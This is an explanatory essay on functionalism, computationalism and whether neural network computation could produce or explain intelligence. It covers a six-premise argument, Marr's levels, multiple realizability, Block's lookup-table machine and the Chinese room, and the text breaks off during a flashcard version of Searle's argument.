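# Functionalism and whether a neural network's computation could explain intelligence

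## The argument and the terms it uses

Functionalism is a position in the philosophy of mind that defines a mental state by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other mental states, regardless of the material involved. Artificial neural networks are computing systems made of many simple connected units, loosely modeled on nerve cells. Combining functionalism with what mathematicians and engineers have learned about such networks leads to the argument that the computation in a network could both produce and explain intelligence, in a machine as in a brain.

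Ilya Sutskever gave a short, popular version of the argument in a speech in June 2025, when he received an honorary doctorate from the University of Toronto, where he had helped develop the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012. He later co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to the university's *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development*. In the speech, of which Shimabukuro (2025) published an extract, he predicted that AI will one day do everything people can do. He reasoned that "the brain is a biological computer" and asked why a digital computer could not do the same. He expected this in three, five or perhaps ten years, and told his listeners that AI could do anything any of them could learn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*.

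Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who founded the company's Paradigms of Intelligence research group, defends the position in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). In *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, Crockett (2025) summarizes Agüera y Arcas's thesis as the claim that the substrate of intelligence is computation, so the right code is enough to create it. Some neuroscientists and philosophers, including Romain Brette and Mazviita Chirimuuta, reject the premise that the brain is literally a computer.

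### Six premises

Sutskever's version leaves several steps unstated. Written out, the argument has six premises.

1. What makes a system intelligent is the organisation of its states, not its material.
2. The organisation that matters is computational.
3. Some network of simple units can carry out any such computation.
4. Learning can reach such a network.
5. The brain's own intelligence comes from network computation of a relevantly similar kind.
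6. Showing how the computation does it counts as an explanation.

Premise 1 applies functionalism, which comes in several varieties, to intelligence. Premise 2 adds computationalism, the view that the processes behind cognition are computations. A person can accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. For example, they might think that the organisation that matters lies in a body's continuous interaction with its surroundings, and that no computation reproduces it. Together, the two premises make up computational functionalism, the view that the right computational organisation is enough for a given mental capacity, though there may be other ways to have that capacity. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) similarly defines computationalism as the view that computation is sufficient for mental states and causes them in humans, which allows for minds that do not compute at all.

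Premise 3 is a mathematical claim. A proof that a suitable network exists need not show how to set the strengths of its connections, so premise 4 adds that training can find them. Premise 5 is about the brain, and only research on brains can settle it. Premise 6 could be false even if the other five were true, because people might build an intelligent network, confirm that it works as the brain does, and still understand neither the network nor the brain.

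Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that a network could be intelligent, and premise 4 adds that someone could arrive at such a network. Premise 5 is the separate claim that the brain's intelligence is network computation. The claim that a particular network explains our intelligence also requires premises 5 and 6, along with evidence about that network.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar distinction between two theses, both of which he accepts. "Computational sufficiency" is the thesis that the right computational structure is enough for a mind, and "computational explanation" is the thesis that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognition and behaviour. *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, argues that computation can explain cognition but does not suffice for it,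 just as a computer can simulate a furnace without being one. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) uses the term "weak computationalism" for a similar view, that any adequate science of cognition must be computational even if minds are not literally computers. Strong computationalism is the view that cognition just is computation.

Sutskever argues from the brain to the machine, so he relies on a version of premise 5 to conclude that a machine could be intelligent. If the brain is intelligent because of what it computes, then at least one computation suffices for intelligence, and some other machine might run it. Chalmers grants that every physical system carries out some computation, including a digesting stomach, but a desktop computer that carried out the stomach's computation would not digest anything. The argument therefore needs more than the claim that the brain is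 a computer. It needs premise 2, that the brain is intelligent because of its computation, and Sutskever's sentence contains no separate argument for that.

In support of premise 1, Agüera y Arcas (2025) points out that our cells make ATP, the molecule that carries their energy, through one chemical pathway that uses oxygen and another that doesn't, and the body can run on ATP from either. He finds the same independence from mechanism in Alan Turing's proof that one universal machine can reproduce the results of any other computing machine. On premise 3, he told an interviewer from MIT's Poggio Lab that he had known that neural networks are general function approximators, which can imitate a very wide range of input-output relations, and had concluded that some arrangement of them could probably do what brains do.

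Premise 4 took him by surprise. In 2015 his team was building next-word prediction for phone keyboards, and nobody he knew expected this work to lead to general intelligence. In 2021 he chatted with LaMDA, a Google language model, and found that it could write short working programs that were not in its training data and explain why a joke was funny. He concluded that the remaining progress would mostly come from scale.

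His evidence for premise 5 is weaker. He told Crockett that the success of large language models, which first learn by predicting the next piece of text, powerfully vindicates the hypothesis that brains are predictors too. His own example of the cell counts against this inference. If two pathways yield the same ATP, a biologist who finds ATP cannot tell from it which pathway the cell used. Similarly, the fact that a machine learned to talk by predicting words does not show that people did. He concedes to Crockett that language models learn very differently from us. He is cautious about premise 6 and compares AI today to the age of steam before statistical physics, when engineers could build heat engines but had no fundamental theory of why they worked.

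### What "intelligence" means here

As a working definition, intelligence is the ability to solve varied and new problems, to learn, and to reason. This definition somewhat favours premise 1, because if intelligence depends only on what a system can do, the system's material can matter only by affecting what it can do. Anyone who thinks intelligence also requires understanding, beyond performance, will disagree with the definition before reaching the premises.

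According to *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025), Agüera y Arcas defines intelligence more broadly, as the ability to model, predict and influence one's own future. He accepts that this makes bacteria and mushrooms intelligent. The narrower definition keeps attention on the abilities people disagree about when they argue about machines.

Functionalism does not imply a single scale of intelligence with people at one point and machines at another. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and worse than people in others, and to combine surprising errors with superhuman insight even within one domain. A network like this could still be intelligent, though its odd errors would be a reason to doubt that it works as we do.

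Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, is a separate question that the six premises don't cover. Agüera y Arcas goes further in his book, where, according to Penguin's description (2025), he also credits certain AI systems with a claim to consciousness and free will.

### Units, weights and activations

A unit receives numbers from outside the network or from other units. It multiplies each number by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the products, and passes on some function of the sum, called its activation. The weight sets how strongly one unit affects another, and a negative weight makes the sender inhibit the receiver, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains.

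Take a unit with three incoming connections. The activations that arrive are 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and the weights are 2.0, 1.0 and −1.5. The weighted sum is

(1.0 × 2.0) + (0.5 × 1.0) + (1.0 × −1.5) = 1.0.

Suppose the unit's function is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a common choice that maps any number x to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 1.0 gives an activation of about 0.73. If the third weight changes from −1.5 to −3.5 and the inputs stay the same, the sum drops to −1.0 and the activation to about 0.27. Learning in a neural network consists of many small changes to the weights.

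In the simplest layout, input units pass their activations to a layer of "hidden" units, which pass theirs to further layers and finally to the output units. All the units compute much the same simple function, so what a network can do depends mainly on its weights. Connectionism is the research programme that explains cognition using such networks. Its usual models leave out the variety of real neurons and the effects of neurotransmitters and hormones, so premise 5 can state only that these networks are similar to the brain in a relevant way.

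### What "in principle" covers

Premise 3 is a claim about what is possible in principle. The standard for such claims is the Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to a finite table of rules. Rescorla (2015) notes in *The Computational Theory of Mind* that it has unlimited time and storage, which no physical computer has. Chalmers thinks this difference is harmless, because a tape of 10^200 squares would be enough for any purpose in cognitive science or AI. But the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. "Possible in principle" therefore means that logic and mathematics do not forbid something, however much time and storage it would need.

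Taken that way, the claim is hard to refute. Computability is a mathematical notion, so only a mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, and no such argument has won general acceptance. *Will AI Succeed?* makes this case, which puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. But it does not show that cognition is computable, and a computer cannot always reproduce a computable process by computing it, as the furnace example shows.

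The amount of computation required matters again for premise 4. *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* contains a proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the work required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic machine could finish it. If the proof accurately describes what engineers are trying to do, it threatens the claim that learning can reach the right network, but not the claim that the right network exists.

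### Marr's three levels

Premises 5 and 6 depend on what it means to understand a system that processes information. The terms for this come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of understanding in *Vision* (1982), using a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level describes what problem the device solves and why that is the right problem. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. According to Marr, these rules define addition. Multiplication would break them, since a single free item would make the whole bill zero.

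The middle level is the procedure and the way the device represents the numbers. A cash register may use Arabic numerals, start from the rightmost digits and carry when a column exceeds nine. With Roman numerals it would need a different and much clumsier method. The bottom level is the physical mechanism. A child who adds two numbers on paper from right to left may follow the same procedure that the register carries out with wires and transistors. Marr's more extreme example is a computer that never loses at tic-tac-toe, which W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

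The levels constrain one another only loosely. Connections are easy to add in a brain, where they grow in three dimensions, and hard to add on a flat chip, so brains suit parallel procedures and conventional computers suit serial ones. Some people take this difference as proof that a computer could never do what a brain does. Marr replied that the difference is at the level of procedure, and that anything programmed in parallel can be rewritten serially. This defends the claim that a machine could be intelligent, but it is a weaker defense of the claim that a given machine explains our intelligence, because that claim concerns the procedure the brain itself uses.

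Premise 5 therefore needs to specify the level at which systems must be "relevantly similar". If solving the same problem is enough, a pocket calculator is relevantly similar to a child doing sums, and the premise has almost no content. Marr had met this difficulty in his own work. In 1976 he and Tomaso Poggio published a procedure for matching the images from the two eyes, one of the steps by which people see depth. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it. Their second procedure, published in 1979, solved the same problem and roughly fitted the human evidence. Such experiments can distinguish between procedures because, as Marr observed, different procedures fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. A comparison between a network and a person therefore has to include their mistakes.

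Premise 6 must meet a stricter standard. Marr held that nobody completely understands an information-processing device without all three levels. The engineers who train a network have its mechanism and can inspect its procedure number by number, but they may be unable to explain what the network computes or why that computation solves the problem. By Marr's standard they would have only part of an explanation, even if the network matched the brain unit for unit.

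## Functionalism: states defined by what they do

Premise 1 is that a system is intelligent because of how its states are organised, whatever it is made of. Philosophers came to think about mental states this way in the 1960s, after finding problems with two earlier theories.

### What went wrong with behaviourism and the identity theory

Logical behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle held that a statement about someone's mind is really a statement about how that person tends to behave. On this view, "Amelia is thirsty" means roughly that Amelia will drink if someone offers her water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a case where such translations fail. Gene believes that it will rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. What Gene does depends on what he wants as well as what he believes, so a behavioural definition of his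 belief has to mention a desire, which is another mental state. Defining a desire likewise requires mentioning other mental states. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, points out that a person who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for one only if she recognises it as ice cream and doesn't care more about losing weight.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a different objection in 1963. He imagined a community of perfect actors who feel pain but, by a law of their nature, have no tendency to show it and always behave as if they felt none. Perfect pretenders would have the tendency to show pain without feeling any. Ryle also denied that mental states are causes. He thought wanting coffee is like being brittle, which is just the fact that a glass breaks easily and doesn't cause it to break. But most people think they reach for the coffee because they want it.

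Behaviourist psychologists had a related problem. They hoped to explain what animals do from stimulus and response alone, but their experiments relied on hunger, which the theory left out. They kept their rats well below normal body weight so that the rats would work for food.

The identity theory, which U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart put forward in the late 1950s, treated mental states as causes of behaviour again. It holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, much as heat is the motion of molecules. The standard example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. Brain states cause movements, so if wanting coffee is a brain state, it can move an arm. But the theory also implies that only creatures with the right nerves can feel pain, so an alien with a different nervous system could not be in pain, however badly hurt and distressed it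 was. Block calls this kind of theory chauvinistic.

Functionalists agreed with identity theorists that mental states are inner causes, but denied that they must be made of a particular material. On a simple functionalist account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause worry, a desire to be rid of the pain and, unless a stronger desire intervenes, wincing. Because this definition mentions other mental states, Gene's umbrella is no longer a counterexample.

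### A drinks machine with two states

Block uses a drinks machine to show that a definition of a mental state can mention other mental states without being circular. The machine sells a Coke for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). The course notes for MIT's *Problems of Philosophy* set out its whole behaviour in a table with two states, S1 and S2.

| Coin | Machine in S1 | Machine in S2 |
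|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | Emit a Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | Emit a Coke; stay in S1 | Emit a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

Suppose the machine starts in S1 and a customer puts in a nickel. Nothing comes out, but the machine moves to S2. A second nickel now produces a Coke and returns the machine to S1. If the second coin had been a dime, the machine would have given her a Coke and a nickel in change. The same coin has different effects depending on the machine's state, so a rule that links each coin to one response cannot describe the machine.

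The table fully specifies what S1 is. Being in S1 means being in the first of two states related as follows. In the first state, a nickel yields nothing and moves the machine to the second, while a dime yields a Coke and leaves the machine in the first. In the second state, a nickel yields a Coke, a dime yields a Coke and a nickel, and either coin returns the machine to the first. S1 and S2 are defined in terms of each other, but this is not viciously circular, because the table defines them together and otherwise refers only to coins and drinks.

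The table also doesn't mention gears or circuits. Block observes that someone could build the machine from a huge variety of materials, or even scatter its parts around the world and have them communicate by radio. If someone proposes a physical state that all such machines share in S1, it is easy to think of another machine that follows the table without it. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, also notes that the same physical state can amount to different functional states, because one type of transistor can do different jobs in different machines.

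Functionalists claim that real desires are states of the same general sort as S1 and S2, but in a system with a far larger table. They don't think a drinks machine wants anything, although S1 works somewhat like a desire for a dime and S2 like a desire for a nickel.

### What fixes the roles

Functionalists agree that a mental state's role makes it the state it is, but they disagree about where to find the right description of that role. In 1960 Putnam compared mental states to the states of a Turing machine without saying that they were the same thing. By 1967 he was identifying mental states with the states of a machine whose table lists, for each state and input, how likely each output and next state is. In this version, machine functionalism, the machine table fixes the roles. Its weakness is that such a machine is in only one state at a time. Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism*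 that the simplest version therefore identifies a mental state with the total state of the machine. But a person can have a headache, believe that it is Tuesday and want lunch all at once, and can keep the headache while the belief changes.

David Lewis and David Armstrong developed analytic functionalism, in which common sense fixes the roles. The relevant description of pain is whatever everybody knows about it, since these platitudes give the word its meaning. Lewis supplied a method for turning a body of such platitudes into definitions, using a device he took from the mathematician Frank Ramsey. Block illustrates it with a deliberately silly theory: pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes brow wrinkling. First replace each mental word with a variable, then state that something fills each place:

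There are states x₁ and x₂ such that pin pricks cause x₁, x₁ causes x₂ and loud noises, and x₂ causes brow wrinkling.

No mental words remain. According to this theory, someone is in pain if there are two such states and the person is in x₁. A serious theory would have hundreds of variables, but the procedure would be the same. Unlike the machine table, this kind of theory lets a person be in many of the states at once. But the platitudes may be too easy to satisfy. Block worried that under such a loose theory, the economy of Bolivia might count as having a mind if its parts happened to affect one another in the right pattern.

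Psychofunctionalists, including Jerry Fodor and Block himself, define mental states using scientific psychology instead of common sense. One of Fodor's examples is the decay of memory traces, a process that psychologists might postulate to explain forgetting and that stress might speed up or slow down. Any process that plays this role is trace decay, whatever its chemistry. Experiments can separate states that common sense confuses, such as depression and listlessness, and can show that a supposed state such as hysteria does not exist. But more detailed descriptions fit fewer creatures. A machine that reasoned well but forgot things in a different pattern from humans would not have our kind of memory. Many psychofunctionalists accept this because they think only psychologically similar creatures share mental states.

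Functionalists of any version can also disagree about what pain is. For Putnam and Fodor, pain is the property of having some state or other that plays the pain role. For Lewis, "pain" refers to whichever state plays the role, which in people is a brain state and in a robot might be a state of its circuits. Block compares this with "the winning number", which is 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. Lewis's reading more easily explains how pain makes someone wince, because a brain state can cause a wince. If the brain state already accounts for the wince, it is hard to see what is left for the role to cause. Premise 1 doesn't depend on which reading is right, because on either one we find out whether a system has a given mental state by checking whether something in it plays that state's role.

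### Functionalism without computation

Because Putnam began with Turing machines, many philosophers came to treat functionalism and computationalism as one doctrine. Piccinini's *The Mind as Neural Software?* traces the confusion partly to Fodor. He illustrated functional analysis with a camshaft, whose function is to lift an engine's valves, but then defined psychological analysis as if it were always a list of instructions. This is a mistake because a system can have a functional organisation without running a program. An engine has one, since its parts do particular jobs and work together, but nobody explains how an engine works by describing a program.

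According to Piccinini (2009), in *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind*, functionalism leads to computationalism only if we add that all functional states are computational. Getting from computationalism to functionalism requires something like the claim that the nature of mental states is entirely computational. Piccinini finds neither addition especially plausible. For example, someone who believes that computation in the brain explains everything people do, but that being conscious takes something more than computation, is a computationalist but not a functionalist about consciousness.

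In 2005, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that functionalism is false because the brain is not a classical computer (one that works more or less like a Turing machine) but a connectionist one. His argument treats functionalism as if it implied that the brain is a classical computer. Piccinini replies that functionalism does not imply that the brain is any kind of computer, so showing that it is not a classical one does not refute functionalism.

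Computational functionalism also survives if it isn't too specific. Piccinini distinguishes a strong form, in which the brain stores programs and executes them with something like a processor, from a general form, in which the mind is the computational organisation of the brain, whatever kind of computing the brain does. Many connectionist networks compute without executing a stored program. If Churchland is right about the brain, the strong form is false, but the general form is unaffected. His claim also gives some support to premise 5.

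### Multiple realizability, premise by premise

The best-known argument for functionalism starts from the thesis that one kind of mental state can have different physical bases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reduces Putnam's argument to two premises and a conclusion, which in plain words run:

1. Different physical kinds can realize the same mental kind.
2. If different physical kinds can realize a mental kind, then that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
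3. So mental kinds are not identical to physical kinds.

Putnam defended the first step in 1967 by pointing out that an identity theorist must find a single physical and chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in whenever they are in pain, and that no possible creature could be in without being in pain. He thought the hypothesis that such a state exists was ambitious and very probably false. Identity theorists meant their claim to cover every mental state, so a single exception would refute it, such as hunger having one physical basis in people and another in octopuses.

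An older version of the encyclopedia's entry applies the first premise to all mental kinds, while the current version applies it to at least some. The weaker premise is enough to argue against a general identity theory, but anyone who wants to apply the conclusion to intelligence must also show that intelligence is one of the kinds with more than one possible basis.

The argument also counts against only one rival of functionalism, so it doesn't establish functionalism itself. To support functionalism, its defenders add that hungry people and hungry octopuses must have something in common that makes them both hungry, and that the best candidate is the role the state plays.

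Lewis and Jaegwon Kim attacked the second step. Scientists identify temperature in a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules, but they need a different account for solids and another for plasmas, and nobody concludes that temperature isn't physical. Perhaps pain is likewise one brain state in dogs and another in people. Block replies that this avoids the question of what dog and human pains have in common that makes them pains. Much of the later literature, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* explains, concerns whether psychology reduces to a physical science. Premise 1 can be true either way, because identifying a mental state with a brain state in humans does not prevent something else from playing the same role in a machine.

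### How common is it really?

More recent critics doubt the first step. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that neuroscientists treat the brains of different species as alike in kind. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann mapped the cortex of several species and gave corresponding areas the same numbers. Researchers still learn about human vision by recording from the brains of monkeys, which would make little sense if each species had its own mechanism for seeing.

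Bechtel and Mundale also accused Putnam's side of describing mental states loosely and brain states finely. "Pain" covers a stubbed toe and a burn, in a person and in a dog, while philosophers describe brain states in far more detail. Bechtel and Mundale argued that brain states look different across species only because of this mismatch. If both are described at the same level of detail, whether loose or fine, pains may vary across species as much as brain states do.

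Neuroscientists' practice is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Monkeys and people inherited their visual areas from a common ancestor, so the similarity shows only that both lineages kept an existing mechanism. Sungsu Kim has made a similar reply to Bechtel and Mundale. Abilities that evolved separately, as flight did in bats and birds, are more informative. If separate lineages repeatedly evolved the same kind of brain for the same ability, that would suggest that few materials or mechanisms can produce it. The octopus, whose last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago, is a much better test than the monkey.

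In *The Multiple Realization Book*, Polger and Shapiro question what should count as a different realization. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one differ physically, but not in how they pull corks, so they are not different realizations of a corkscrew in any interesting sense. A spring mousetrap and a glue mousetrap are different realizations of a mousetrap, because they differ in the features that catch the mouse. Two brains are therefore an example of multiple realization only if they do the same thing by relevantly different means. Many of the usual examples fail this standard, because either the mechanisms turn out to be alike or the abilities turn out to be different.

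This is a good reason not to treat multiple realization as an established fact about animals, but it does less damage to premise 1 than it may seem to. Suppose engineers copied a brain's organisation into silicon, part for part, and the copy reasoned as well as the original. By Polger and Shapiro's standard, this might be the same mechanism in a new material, like the aluminium corkscrew, and so not a case of multiple realization. Premise 1 would still be true of the copy, since premise 1 is only that the material does not matter. If a machine instead solved the same problems by different means, the ability to solve them would have two real realizations, as catching mice does.

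The more serious threat is that only living tissue might be able to play these roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* reports a suggestion, credited to Rosa Cao (2022) among others, that the human mind depends on the brain's electrical impulses together with other features of the body, including its hormones. The more of these details the role includes, the less likely it is that anything but a body like ours could fill it. A functionalist can reply that a mind without such a body is still conceivable, but that is little help to someone trying to build one.

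### Why Putnam gave up his own view

Putnam was among functionalism's critics. In the early 1970s he abandoned the idea that mental states are Turing machine states, partly because a Turing machine's state is the state of the whole machine at an instant, and a mental state such as jealousy is nothing like that. In *Representation and Reality* (1988) he rejected the broader idea that mental states are computational states of any kind.

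One of his arguments used his own idea of multiple realizability against his own functionalism. If creatures with different physical states can share a belief, he reasoned, so can creatures with different computational states. Two people, or a person and a Martian, might both believe that there are cats in the neighbourhood while in effect running different programs. So there is no more reason to expect a single computational state behind every instance of the belief than a single brain state.

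This problem gets worse because roles depend on other roles. Block and Fodor had noticed that if one person says "damn" on stubbing a toe and another says "darn", their pains have different effects. Strictly speaking, their pains therefore play different roles, and so do the desires and beliefs connected with those pains. If functionalists count every such difference, two people will share almost no mental states. To avoid this, they have to say which differences to ignore, and Putnam doubted that anyone could do so in computational terms.

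He also drew on a thought experiment of his own from the 1970s. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the stuff in its rivers and taps, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical structure. A person on Earth and her twin may have the same internal organisation, yet her thoughts are about water and her twin's are about something else. If so, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, and no description of internal states can capture it. (Putnam argued as well that even a rock runs every program, on a loose enough notion of what running a program is.)

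Functionalists can answer by extending the roles into the world, so that the input to a belief about water is water itself and not just activity in the senses. Or they can settle for a rough match between roles, as Lewis did. Neither answer is fully worked out. The first implies that the twins do not share beliefs even though they act alike, and the second needs a principled way to decide how close the match must be.

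### What premise 1 needs

These objections matter much less for intelligence than for pain or belief. Piccinini notes that functionalism comes in stronger and weaker versions, depending on how many mental states it covers. Premise 1 needs only a version that covers intelligence. In the Twin Earth case, the twins think about different liquids, but neither reasons better than the other. Similarly, if two functionally alike people saw different colours, one green where the other saw red, that might show something about colour experience, but both would sort tomatoes equally well. Ned Block's Chinese nation, in which a whole population acts out the workings of one brain, also mainly challenges functionalism about experience.

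The objection from Putnam's perfect actors also does not apply to intelligence. A person can hide pain or fake it, but someone who reliably solves new problems is not faking the ability to solve them. This will not satisfy critics who also require understanding, as John Searle does in his Chinese room argument.

The premise requires only that some organisation of states makes a system intelligent and would still do so in another material. There may be many such organisations, just as there are many programs that play chess. The premise therefore does not require every intelligent system to share one computational state, which Putnam came to think was impossible.

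The argument could still fail if reasoning depends on the chemistry of neurons as closely as pain may depend on the chemistry of the body. The organisation that matters would then be so fine-grained that only a brain could have it, and premise 1 would be true but useless to an engineer. Critics of multiple realizability have shown that this is possible, but they have not identified a step in learning or reasoning that only living tissue can perform.

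## Whether the right organisation is enough

Philosophers have also tested premise 1 by imagining a system that behaves like a thinking person, or that shares a person's inner organisation, and asking whether it would really think. Some of these cases seem to count against functionalism but actually count against behaviourism, or against the idea that a program alone can produce a mind.

### A machine that looks up every answer

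Ned Block described the simplest such system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He began with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first gives behaviourists the best definition of intelligence he can build on this test: the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A paralysed person and a clever person who plays dumb both have this capacity, so neither is a counterexample. A perfect pretender seems impossible, because anything that could pretend so well to be intelligent would apparently have to be intelligent.

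Block then describes a machine that perfectly imitates intelligent conversation. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's side makes sense throughout. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine meets the behaviourist definition of intelligence, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any clever pun it makes was thought up by a programmer for that conversation.

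The list would be absurdly long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a conversation of 1,000 words, which is less than ten minutes of talk, there are 50,000 choices for each word. The number of possible sequences is

50,000^1,000 = 5^1,000 × 10^4,000 ≈ 10^699 × 10^4,000 = 10^4,699.

Most of these are gibberish, which Block's own estimate leaves out. He starts from the psychologist George Miller's figure of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes (arbitrarily, as he admits) that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's test. That gives 10^1,500 conversations. A smaller version of the machine stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so the number of conversations depends only on the judge's choices. If the judge types fifty of the hundred sentences, this version still needs about 10^750 replies, far more than there are atoms in the observable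 universe.

Block replies that the size doesn't matter to his argument, because behaviourists were making a claim about what intelligence is, and a machine that is only logically possible is enough to refute it. But size does matter when we judge real machines. A network with a trillion weights could store only a tiny fraction of 10^750 replies, so it cannot be Block's machine. It could still rely on memorised material and tricks. Block imagined a hybrid of a small table and tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father".

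If Block is right that his machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one is intelligent. Functionalists can accept this, unlike behaviourists, because they define mental states partly by their relations to one another. Suppose the judge mentions that her brother is allergic to nuts, and half an hour later asks what to cook for him. A person would answer using a belief about the allergy, and would use the same belief to decide what to pack for his picnic. Block's machine has no such belief. Its only state is its place in the list, and each answer about the brother is a separate entry that somebody wrote in advance.

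Block thought his machine gave some support to functionalism's critics, because it removes one defence. If a friend's head turned out to contain a crowd of tiny people simulating a mind, some functionalists would reply that inner differences don't matter unless they affect behaviour. Block's machine rules out that reply, so they have to argue that the crowd has the right inner organisation.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott makes the best objection to Block. He points out that nobody has to write the table by hand. If cognitive scientists one day produce a working computer model of somebody's mind, a program could convert that model into a table by automatic rules, much as software engineers optimise slow code. Anyone who grants that the model thinks should then grant that the table, as an optimised version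 of the model, thinks too. He says we go wrong by looking at the trivial search program and ignoring the table.

A functionalist can answer that rules can preserve a program's outputs without preserving the steps that produce them. For example, someone could run a program that multiplies by adding and carrying on every pair of whole numbers below a thousand, store the answers in a table and delete the program. The table would give the correct answers, but looking one up would involve no adding or carrying. On this view, the thinking happened when somebody compiled the table, and the table only stores the results.

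The working definition of intelligence as the ability to solve new problems needs care here, because no problem is new to Block's machine. Its programmers have already solved all of them. Block reports that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could reply to such cases that the whole task of intelligence is to avoid searching through exponentially many possibilities. He answers that this reply gives up behaviourism, because it puts a condition on the inner process. Premise 1 already includes such a condition, so its defenders can accept Newell and Simon's point.

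### The Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 thought experiment challenges a position that is harder to refute than the one Block's challenges, because the machine may run any program. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand the questions or his answers.

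The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes a narrow conclusion of Searle's argument from a broad one. The narrow conclusion is that programming a computer may make it seem to understand language but cannot make it understand. The broad conclusion is that human minds are not computational systems and must result from biological processes. Searle's reason for both is that a program consists of rules about the shapes of symbols, and these rules never determine what the symbols mean.

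Defenders of AI most often give the systems reply. They agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese but hold that the whole system does, including the rule book and the notes he keeps. The man does the job of a computer's processor, which nobody expects to understand anything. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

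This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing in him does. But suppose someone asks him in English whether he knows Chinese, and he says no. When asked the same question in Chinese, he follows the rules and writes that he does, since he grew up in Shanghai. The states behind the Chinese answers barely affect those behind the English ones. By functionalist standards, he hosts a second set of beliefs. Searle found that absurd, but a functionalist will say it sounds absurd because nobody has ever met such a man.

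According to the robot reply, the symbols would have meaning if the computer controlled a robot that could see and move. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach him as more uninterpreted symbols, and that he could move the robot's arms without knowing he was doing so. He also pointed out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that running the program is not enough and that connections to the world are needed too. Functionalists who define beliefs partly by their causes in the world, as some do in response to Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, can accept this.

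A third group proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle then replaced the rule book with a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man follows instructions for turning the valves until a Chinese answer comes out, and neither he nor the pipes understand it. In Searle's view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of the firings but leave out the brain's power to produce understanding. In 1990 he applied the same idea to connectionist networks by imagining a gym full of people who don't speak Chinese, each doing the work of a few units.

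Paul and Patricia Churchland answered Searle in the same magazine. They calculated that a gym matching the brain's connections would need the population of more than 10,000 Earths, a scale at which nobody has reliable intuitions. They also compared Searle to a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The man is wrong because a magnet waved by hand produces waves of far too low a frequency to see. The comparison shows that failing to notice understanding in a slow, clumsy version of a process is weak evidence that the process cannot produce it, though it doesn't show that networks understand.

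### Flashcards and language models

Searle wrote about programs that apply hand-written rules to symbols, whereas large language models represent words as long lists of numbers and learn from data how to turn one list into another. Several philosophers have concluded that the Chinese room no longer applies. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* goes further, arguing that such models fatally undermine Searle's argument. Brinz (2025) takes the contrary view in *The Flashcard Sorter*, which updates the room to match how these models work.

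In his version, you volunteer for a study in which you sort cards with unfamiliar pictograms into boxes. Each morning a parcel of boxes arrives. You put one box aside, follow a book called MODEL to fill a new box from the others, and compare your result with the box you put aside. You then use a second book, TRAINING, to correct the rules in MODEL based on the difference. Later you fill several boxes a day, and a single extra card each morning determines the next correction. After some months the corrections stop and you just sort.

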